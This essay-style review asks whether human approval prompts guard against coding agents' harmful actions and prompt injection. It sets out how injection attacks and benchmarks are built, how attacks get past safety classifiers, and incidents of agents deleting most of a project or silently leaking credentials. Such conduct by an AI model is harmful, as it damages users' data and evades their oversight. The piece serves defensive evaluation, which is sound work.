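These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they are hard to interpret without knowing how the flagging works. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious unintended harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic has not published what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Without the counts, readers also can't judge whether the difference is due to chance, because 6.3% could be six sessions out of 95 or 630 out of 10,000.

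Users also chose their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves will do their most dangerous work under manual approval, so production-level harm will show up there. Other differences could count against auto mode. For example, it lets Claude work longer without interruption, and more can go wrong in a longer session.

The grading could also favour auto mode. In March, Anthropic reported that when its classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. The model that graded the flagged sessions had to make a similar judgement about what the user had asked for. If it made the same mistake, it counted some of the classifier's misses as harm the user had requested, and the 2.4% excludes them.

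The result is still evidence from real work that serious harm gets past manual approval, and the gap is large. But some of the harm may have occurred without a failed review, because allow rules in a Manual mode session can let a harmful command run without a prompt. The study also mostly measures the agent's own errors, which are far more common in ordinary sessions than attacks. A classifier might be better than people at noticing that Claude has gone beyond its instructions, yet no better than people against an attacker who has studied the classifier.

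### Harm that people reported

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides evidence from outside the vendors, drawn from 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from issues that users filed on GitHub. Of the 290 reports, 158 involve confirmed harm to someone, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness. The researchers labelled the causes with the help of an agent and checked its work by hand.

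Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and the others involved uninformative prompts. Those 80 cases are not evidence of how well people review prompts, because the users weren't reviewing them. They support the argument that prompts and other restrictions drive people to switch off protection. One Cursor user, for example, turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

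Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 reports, compared with 130 in which the model simply took a wrong action. That ratio is a poor guide to the relative risk, because people notice and report a deleted folder, but a stolen password may leave no sign. In 8% of the reports where the researchers could tell whether the affected user knew of the harm, the user remained unaware, typically because the agent had silently leaked credentials and a security researcher had found the problem. People also rarely file a report when a prompt leads them to refuse a bad command, so the reports can show how prompts fail but not how often they do.

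### Browser warnings, where the right answer was known

In one large field study, the click-through rate does provide some information about danger. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used records from Firefox and Chrome to see how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013. Some warned of malware (harmful software) or phishing (sites that trick people into giving up passwords). Others warned that the browser couldn't verify a site's certificate, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or only that the site's owner made a mistake.

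| Warning | Continued past it in Firefox | Continued past it in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the share of people who continued is close to a miss rate. That share is fairly low, which surprised researchers who were used to thinking of users as oblivious. The certificate figures can't be read the same way, because many of those warnings were false alarms and the records didn't show which. The approval rate for permission prompts has the same limitation.

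The gap between 33.0% and 70.2% is also a reason not to treat a click-through rate as a fact about people. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the gap to the design of Firefox's certificate warning, which showed a policeman and called the connection "untrusted". But part of it may come from which warnings each browser counted. Firefox could remember an exception, so a user who kept returning to the same faulty site saw one warning, while a Chrome user saw one on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed. This removed warnings that people would probably have heeded, and could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Allow rules and bypass mode similarly affect which prompts count toward Claude Code's approval rate.

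Claude Code's records are good evidence that prompts are a burden and that people steadily remove them. But the records have no equivalent of the browsers' list of known malicious sites to identify the commands that users should have refused. Even a deliberate search for dangerous actions may not identify them. In its February study, Anthropic found clusters of activity by other companies' agents that looked like data theft. It believed that many were security tests but had no reliable way to distinguish them from actual theft.

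An investigator can get around this by planting a dangerous command and recording the answer, but the setting can then affect the answer. In earlier laboratory studies of similar Firefox certificate warnings, 55% to 80% of participants continued, compared with 33.0% in ordinary use. Akhawe and Felt note that in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

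## Experiments in which people are shown a dangerous command

For the experiment described in its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

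| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals of 143 and 937 and the counts of 800 and 6, and the other numbers are calculated from these. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so their miss rate, m, was 86.4%. Auto mode caught 89%. In a sample of this size, chance could move the testers' catch rate by about two percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap between the testers and auto mode.

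Combining a person with a classifier can still help if the person catches commands the classifier misses, but the testers in this experiment rarely did. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the two sets of decisions had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Apparently the commands that got past the classifier also looked less alarming to people. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

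This makes it harder to justify keeping the prompts on top of a classifier. The earlier break-even estimate of about 970 hours per successful attack was based on users catching one in seven of the attacks that another defence let through. If they catch only one in 19, as these testers did, and the classifier performs as it did here, the break-even figure rises to about 2,400 hours, which is more than a year's work.

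The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. By that stage, the testers were refusing dangerous commands hardly more often than Claude Code's users refuse ordinary prompts, which is 3% of the time.

Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it accounts for only a small part of the misses, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. That early catch rate of 17% was already below the 20% minimum that Turan's simulation set for a tired reviewer. The size of the decline is uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the later 5% come from different people, and those who click through quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic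 doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random.

### How far the result applies to real work

The code wasn't the testers' own, and neither were any passwords or customer records that a bad command might expose. Having little to lose may have made them careless, as in the laboratory studies of browser warnings. Developers working on their own machines may well read more carefully. But even tripling the testers' catch rate would bring it to only 41%, less than half of auto mode's.

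The planted commands were easier to spot than a real attack might be. Anthropic calls them clearly dangerous, and nobody had disguised them as part of the job. Only the prompt's text changed, so the commands presumably also didn't fit what the agent had been doing, which gave attentive testers another clue. Disguised commands would probably get more approvals. Auto mode's 89% has the same weakness, because nobody had adapted these commands to get past the classifier.

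Each tester saw only one command, so the experiment also can't show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or whether a seventh of people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, an employer could keep manual approval for a few people who are good at it.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would also catch about 14% of the dangerous ones. The testers probably refused far fewer harmless prompts than that, but without the figure we can't tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognising danger. We also can't tell how much useful work auto mode would have blocked to reach 89%.

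Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and chose the commands and the setting. Even so, the result counts against frequent approval prompts as a safeguard.

### A game in which a third of the commands were dangerous

People did much better in a browser game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) analyses more than 40,000 runs of a game in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The runs contain 409,000 decisions, about ten per run. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of those threats.

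| Kind of threat | Share that players missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to how the computer behaves | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the task, for example to stored credentials | 35.0% |

The commands in the first row are the closest match to Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands, and players missed them about a seventh as often as the testers missed Anthropic's. The last two rows are more worrying for prompt injection, because an attacker who wants passwords has no reason to destroy anything.

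Players did worst when the danger was in a file and not in the visible command. Three of the game's 37 threats ran a script that had an ordinary name but harmful contents, which were stored in one of the project's files. Players approved these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. They approved one of the three 64.7% of the time, the highest rate for any threat. The game even showed the suspicious contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Three commands are a small sample of the ways to hide something, but the result fits the reports of uninformative prompts in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

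The prompts for these commands didn't include the information that would have revealed the danger, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. A developer would have had to check the log or open the file for every routine script the agent wanted to run. A product could display the script's contents in the prompt, but most of the game's players still approved when they had the contents close by.

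Players who caught every threat often blocked many safe commands too. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the others who caught every threat blocked everything. Players blocked a harmless command that cleared out old build files 45% of the time, and one that pointed the computer to a company's internal software source 59% of the time. In ordinary work, someone who refused one safe command in five would have an approval rate of about 80%. The actual rate among Claude Code's users is 97%. This is indirect evidence about attacks, because it shows that these users aren't protecting themselves by refusing whatever looks doubtful, as many players did.

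At the other extreme, 7% of players approved every command. This spread suggests that people differ a great deal in how they review commands, although ten commands are too few to measure anyone's ability, and one person could play many times. The players had also chosen to play, many after reading about the game on the technology forum Hacker News. Some of the answers were debatable. The game counted opening a personal settings file as a threat because some developers keep passwords there, but 45.9% of players approved it, which is the right choice for a developer who keeps no secrets in that file.

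The game's author warns that threats are much rarer in daily work than in the game, and that the players were under artificial time pressure. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a run. The author thinks the rise may reflect fatigue, or players rushing as the clock ran out.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Players knew that threats were coming and lost points for approving them. Anthropic's testers were there to do a coding job, and each saw one planted command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. The differences in purpose and in how rare the threats were probably both affected the results, though rarity has been studied more.

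In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for banned objects in simulated X-ray images of luggage. Reducing the share of images that contained one from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, even though the objects were no harder to see.

The effect also occurs among experts doing their real jobs. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 scans with breast cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the scans showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but only 12% in the later session. The scans were the same, so the difference must come from the circumstances in which people read them.

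People seem to adjust both to how often they find anything and to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If permission prompts work similarly, a developer who regularly stops an agent from deleting too much might still miss an attempt to copy a password because they have never seen one.

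A simple model shows how people could miss a larger share of dangerous commands when these are rare, without becoming worse at telling them from safe ones. Suppose that each command looks suspicious to some degree, that dangerous commands look more suspicious on average, and that a player refuses any command above a personal threshold. Suppose also that the player catches 66% of threats and wrongly blocks 20% of safe commands. (The 20% is an assumption, since scalex.dev doesn't give an average.) If suspiciousness follows a bell curve for each type of command, and the curves are equally wide, their centres are about 1.25 standard deviations apart.

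Now the player goes back to work, where nearly every command is safe, and raises the threshold until they refuse only 3% of safe commands. The curves haven't moved, so the player is as good as before at telling safe commands from dangerous ones, but the catch rate falls from 66% to about 27%. In this model, a person can have both the game's catch rate and the approval rate of ordinary use only by getting better at telling the two kinds of command apart.

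Anthropic's testers caught half that many, so a higher threshold may not be the whole explanation. Some testers may not have read the prompt at all. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. People may also get into the habit of answering "nothing here" and do it too quickly. A radiologist who notices such a slip can return to the scan, but a developer may not be able to undo a command that has already run.

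Most of this evidence comes from people searching pictures, whereas judging a command requires understanding a line of text. Neither Anthropic nor scalex.dev varied the share of dangerous commands while keeping everything else the same, so their results can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity. Quadrupling the game's 11.7% miss rate would give about 47%, still far below the testers' 86.4%, which suggests that the testers' lack of warning and low stakes also mattered. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one per session, which could make users miss a larger share than the testers did, although having their own files at risk could make them miss fewer.

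### Planting false threats in real work

Airports measure how staff respond to rare threats on the job. The US Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) Threat Image Projection system adds a fictional gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that airport managers must check each screener's results every month. Screeners who find less than a target percentage of the fictional threats must take remedial training. The TSA also tests checkpoints by sending people through with real prohibited items, about 6,500 times a year under one programme.

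Anthropic's experiment already used the main part of such a system, a prompt whose text changes while the underlying action stays harmless. A vendor could do the same in the sessions of customers who consent. This would measure how often people catch dangerous commands when their own code is at stake and they are doing their usual work with the usual number of prompts. Planting several commands per person over some months would also show whether a few careful users make most of the catches. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't report such a test.

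Planted threats may also make people more attentive. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among rotated Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

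In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for both a T and an O, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that their attention had shifted towards shapes resembling the letter they had seen most, and that they weren't searching more thoroughly. A company that planted only deletion commands might therefore make its developers better at noticing deletions but not much better at noticing scripts that leak data. An attacker who knew which commands the company planted could use a different kind.

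Other attempts to reduce the effect of rarity have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but false alarms also increased. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. These results are a reason to value planted commands mainly for measurement and to treat any gain in attention as a bonus.

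This kind of measurement needs upkeep. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no Threat Image Projection results in fiscal year 2013. The TSA had turned the system off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because their software was incompatible with it. GAO did not publish the screeners' scores, partly because it doubted that the data were reliable. The TSA also has to keep revising its library of images, replacing those that nearly everyone finds and checking whether those that most people miss are realistic. A vendor that tested users with planted commands would also have to choose how hard to make them, and could make its users look good or bad by choosing easy or hard ones.

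### People who supervise agents

Several smaller studies tested people on work agents do outside the command line, or on the code agents write. None measured responses to injected shell commands, but they help explain why people let bad actions through.

Sometimes people approve an action because they don't mind it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of these. But 88% of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Many people would be glad of the call,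 so counting every approval as a miss overstates how often participants failed to notice an unrequested action. Approvals of Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands are much less likely to have this explanation.

Other failures happen because people never look at the relevant text. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people to carry out tasks on web pages that the researchers had tampered with. The participants did the tasks themselves instead of supervising an agent, so the study measures what people notice on a page, not how they review an agent's requests. One manipulation was a privacy policy that contained harmful instructions. Although the researchers had told participants to avoid privacy violations, 38 of the 39 accepted the policy, and about 90% went on to enter sensitive information that the task didn't need. The personal details were fictional,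 which may have made participants less careful. The six web agents tested followed the planted instructions in 18% to 74% of cases. Those agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison with people is out of date, though people presumably still skip privacy policies.

Watching an agent can narrow a person's attention. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as pre-ticked boxes and costs that appear late. People who supervised an agent avoided ten of the 16 more often than people who worked alone, did equally well on four and worse on two. Yet the supervisors noticed fewer of the manipulations. They followed the agent's path across the page and paid little attention to the rest. They often avoided a trick only because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

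People are also poor judges of whether they have checked enough. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. The success rate was 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers, although each group had only six or seven people.

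People usually spend seconds, not minutes, on a permission prompt, and it contains much less to review than a whole function, so the two success rates aren't comparable. But the result on confidence is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which developers say how carefully they read prompts, because people who miss a problem may sincerely believe that they checked for it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of displaying an agent's work and similarly found that a better interface raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

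### Whether fewer prompts would work better

Planting dangerous commands among ordinary ones can show how often people catch an attack, which the approval rate from ordinary use cannot. The results so far count against frequent prompts. In the one large experiment that resembled ordinary coding, people let through six out of seven dangerous commands, and after 50 prompts they let through nearly all of them. A defender of human review could accept this and propose asking less often, in the hope that people would then read what they approve.

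Anthropic's own figures give only modest support to that proposal. Fewer prompts might keep the rate near the 17% seen early in a session, rather than falling to 5%, but 17% is still low. A different design might do better, because the testers had no reason to think an early prompt was more important than a late one. If a product asked only about unusual or risky actions, people might learn that each prompt deserved attention.

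Yan's experiment included a version of this design. For 44 of the participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants saw a little over half as many prompts as those asked to approve every action, and most of their prompts concerned something the user hadn't requested. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw every prompt. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. However, the sessions were too short for much fatigue to set in, and some of the group with standing rules were recruited later and not randomly assigned.

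The evidence is more encouraging for prompts at moments that people already regard as important. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. They wanted to make decisions about money themselves and were happy to leave form-filling to the agent. People can examine an action and still misjudge it, but Anthropic's testers may not have examined the actions at all.

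Another option is to have people review the agent's plan before it acts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four kinds of supervision among 48 people using live websites. When people reviewed a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but the review did less to help people correct such actions once they appeared. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a decision was needed. Reviewing a plan helps less with injection than with an agent's own mistakes, because the user normally approves the plan before the agent has read the attacker's text. The product could still use the plan as a record of what the user agreed to and highlight a command that departs from it.

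Warnings can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so a larger study could easily produce different numbers. If the pattern holds, a general reminder at the start of a session will have worn off long before an injected command arrives. The product would have to warn the user at the dangerous command itself, so something other than the user must first recognise the danger.

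## Attack tests that measure how often injected instructions succeed

A permission prompt for an injected command appears only after the agent has followed the planted instruction. The experiments in the previous section did not test whether an agent would do so, because the researchers wrote the dangerous command themselves and recorded how a person answered. In an attack test, researchers plant an instruction in something the agent reads and record whether the agent carries it out, usually with nobody there to approve or refuse.

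### How an attack test is built

The tester needs a task for the agent, a planted instruction, a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded, and a number of attempts. *CodeIPI*, a small test for coding agents in a public collection hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, has 45 cases. In 35 of them, the material the agent works on contains a planted instruction. The other ten are harmless and show whether the agent raises false alarms. The agent works in an isolated container with ordinary programming tools and no network connection. The container also holds fake secrets, called canaries, which are there only to reveal whether an agent has accessed or leaked them.

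The measured success rate depends heavily on how the tester defines success. If an attacker tells an agent to open a password file and send the contents somewhere, and the agent only opens the file, one tester might count the attack as a success and another as a failure. Their attack success rates would then differ even if the agent behaved identically in both tests.

How often an injection succeeds also depends on the user's task. Suppose an attacker has added a line to a project's setup notes. A user who asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake gives it no reason to act on that line, but a user who asks it to "set up the project as described in the notes" has more or less told it to. Both requests are normal, so a test that uses only the first kind will make the agent look safer than it is for people who make the second kind.

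Testers also report the results of repeated attempts either as the share of all attempts that succeed or as the share of scenarios in which at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. The second figure is always at least as high as the first and usually much higher. News coverage often confuses the two.

### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and lets researchers compare models on the same attacks. But it goes out of date because developers learn what the attacks look like and train their models to resist them.

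Transferred attacks are attacks developed against one model and then used on another. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark of them with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report Anthropic released with the model, the benchmark has 37 scenarios covering coding, other tool use and work in graphical interfaces. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that worked well across several models.

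*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one of those competitions, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

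The choice of attacks can change a model's score by a factor of about ten. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% in the competition. The scenarios were different, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the competition figure includes every failed idea that participants tried, while a benchmark keeps attacks that have already worked against some target.

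Selection also makes it hard to compare models. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not in it. Anthropic now reports benchmark results only for models that were not in the competitions. That makes the comparison fairer, but every published score then measures how a model handles attacks designed for other models. A real attacker targeting Claude Code users would design attacks for the model those users have.

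An adaptive test comes closer to this, whether the attacker is a person or a program. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained by rewarding it for each successful injection. Anthropic's adaptive tests allow up to 200 attempts per scenario.

Adaptive results from different months are difficult to compare because the attacker improves too. In February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reported. In June, adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 2.09% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8 and 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the Fable 5 system card. Opus 4.8 may have been more vulnerable than Opus 4.6, or Anthropic's attacker may have improved. Only the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which appeared in the same card, is very useful for judging the models.

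### Results for recent models

Injection success rates are trending down across Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the comparison, so the injection results don't mean that it is more cautious in general. Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in injection tests covering coding, tool use, screen control and browsing.

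Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers switched on. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 can answer in place of Fable 5.1, which means the score partly reflects Opus 4.8. Users get the same substitution, so the score describes the product reasonably well, but the model less well. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra protection.

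A single attack from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, released in July, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates after 15 attempts: 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 card warns against relying on results from a fixed set of attacks.

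OpenAI published its own figures for the GPT-5.6 family on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's rate was much lower, about 0.05%, for what OpenAI calls direct injection, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions. That rate does not measure the risk from a poisoned file or web page.

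None of these figures can be assumed to hold for the models that have since replaced the ones tested, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, both released in November. A new model can be worse than its predecessor at resisting a particular kind of attack, and attackers have had more time to practise.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The gap between this prediction and the measured rates shows how far the attempts are from being independent.

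| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the predictions in every row, and the gap widens with more attempts. If attempts were independent, the attacker in the third row would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth try. Successes evidently cluster in certain scenarios, where attacks on a model succeed quite easily, while in others every attack tried so far has failed.

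This helps defenders in one respect, because repeating an attack raises its chance of success by less than the one-attempt rate suggests. But it also makes that rate a poor measure of the risk in any particular scenario. An average of 0.2% could mean that every scenario carries a one in 500 risk, or that one scenario in 500 fails every time. In the second case, an attacker who found that scenario could use it for every attack.

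Attackers outside a laboratory don't always learn whether an attempt worked, so they adapt more slowly. But they can reach many agents at once, as in Anthropic's example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.2%, it would succeed twice on average. Because all the agents would be reading the same text, though, the likelier outcomes are that it fails on all of them or works on many.

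### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it cited figures from a test of whole products. It had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible harmful action such as leaking private data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

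| Product and setting | Model | Attack success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0 of 2,160 |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Claude models, average | 0.09% | about 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Anthropic published the percentages, and the counts follow from them, on the assumption that the bypass average covers the same three models.

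The most quoted result is the zero for auto mode, but the second row shows that attacks on the Claude models succeeded only about twice in 2,160 attempts with no reviewer of any kind. Auto mode can therefore have stopped only about two attacks in this test. Even if it made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the bypass runs. The evaluation is strong evidence that these Claude models resist this kind of attack, but it gives hardly any evidence of how well the classifier that replaced the permission prompts works.

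The Codex results show more about what an automated reviewer can add, because more attacks reached the reviewer. Successful attacks fell 69%, from 137 under Full Access to 42 under Auto-review. For Claude, a browser test in the Opus 5 system card is more informative. The Decoder reports that across 129 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode's protections and never with them. Without the protections, attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 (0.93%) than against Opus 5.

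Several features of the Trajectory Labs test limit the comparison between the two companies. Both products used the same simple browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out any safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools return text, and any safeguards in OpenAI's extension might have stopped some of the browser attacks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic paid for the test and decided to publish it, although it had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

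Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so all the tested models faced transferred attacks. These may work best on Opus 4.7's close relatives, which would make the low Claude figures more impressive. But Anthropic has had good reason to train Opus 4.7's weaknesses out of its successors, and attacks optimised against an old GPT model might have ranked the models differently. OpenAI's own tests put Sol's rate at 3.77%, a fifth of the Full Access figure, so the rate depends on who writes the attacks and how the agent is set up.

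Anthropic reports no runs with manual approval, so the evaluation doesn't directly compare auto mode with a person. The 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers allows a rough comparison. If people caught that share of the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate would fall from 19.03% to 16.4%, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review. For the Claude models, it would fall from 0.09% to 0.08%. Real users might do better or worse than the testers, but the choice of reviewer barely affects the result for a model that already resists nearly all the attacks in a test.

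### What zero successes in 720 attempts can rule out

A test can record no successes even when the true success rate is above zero. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

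With 720 attempts, the upper bound is about 0.4% if the attempts are independent. But they consist of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and an agent that recognises an attack on the first run will probably recognise it on the other nine. If the repeats add no information, the effective sample size is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%. One in 25 attacks of this type could then work every time, and a sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The right bound is between 0.4% and 4%, probably nearer 4%, because successes cluster strongly in the tests of Opus 4.5.

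Combining the results for the three Claude models triples the number of attempts but doesn't help much. The models faced the same attacks, and they are likely to share weaknesses because the same company trained them by similar methods.

The same rule applies to the other results of zero. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test's 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3%. *CodeIPI* recorded no false alarms, but it had only ten harmless cases, and an agent that raised false alarms 10% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of raising none in ten cases.

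More scenarios would lower these bounds, but only for attacks like the ones in the test. The rule of three holds only if future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones, and an adaptive attacker deliberately looks for attacks outside the test. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. That is compatible with zero successes in 720 attempts, because Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code against a particular set of attacks and Rehberger looked for one outside that set.

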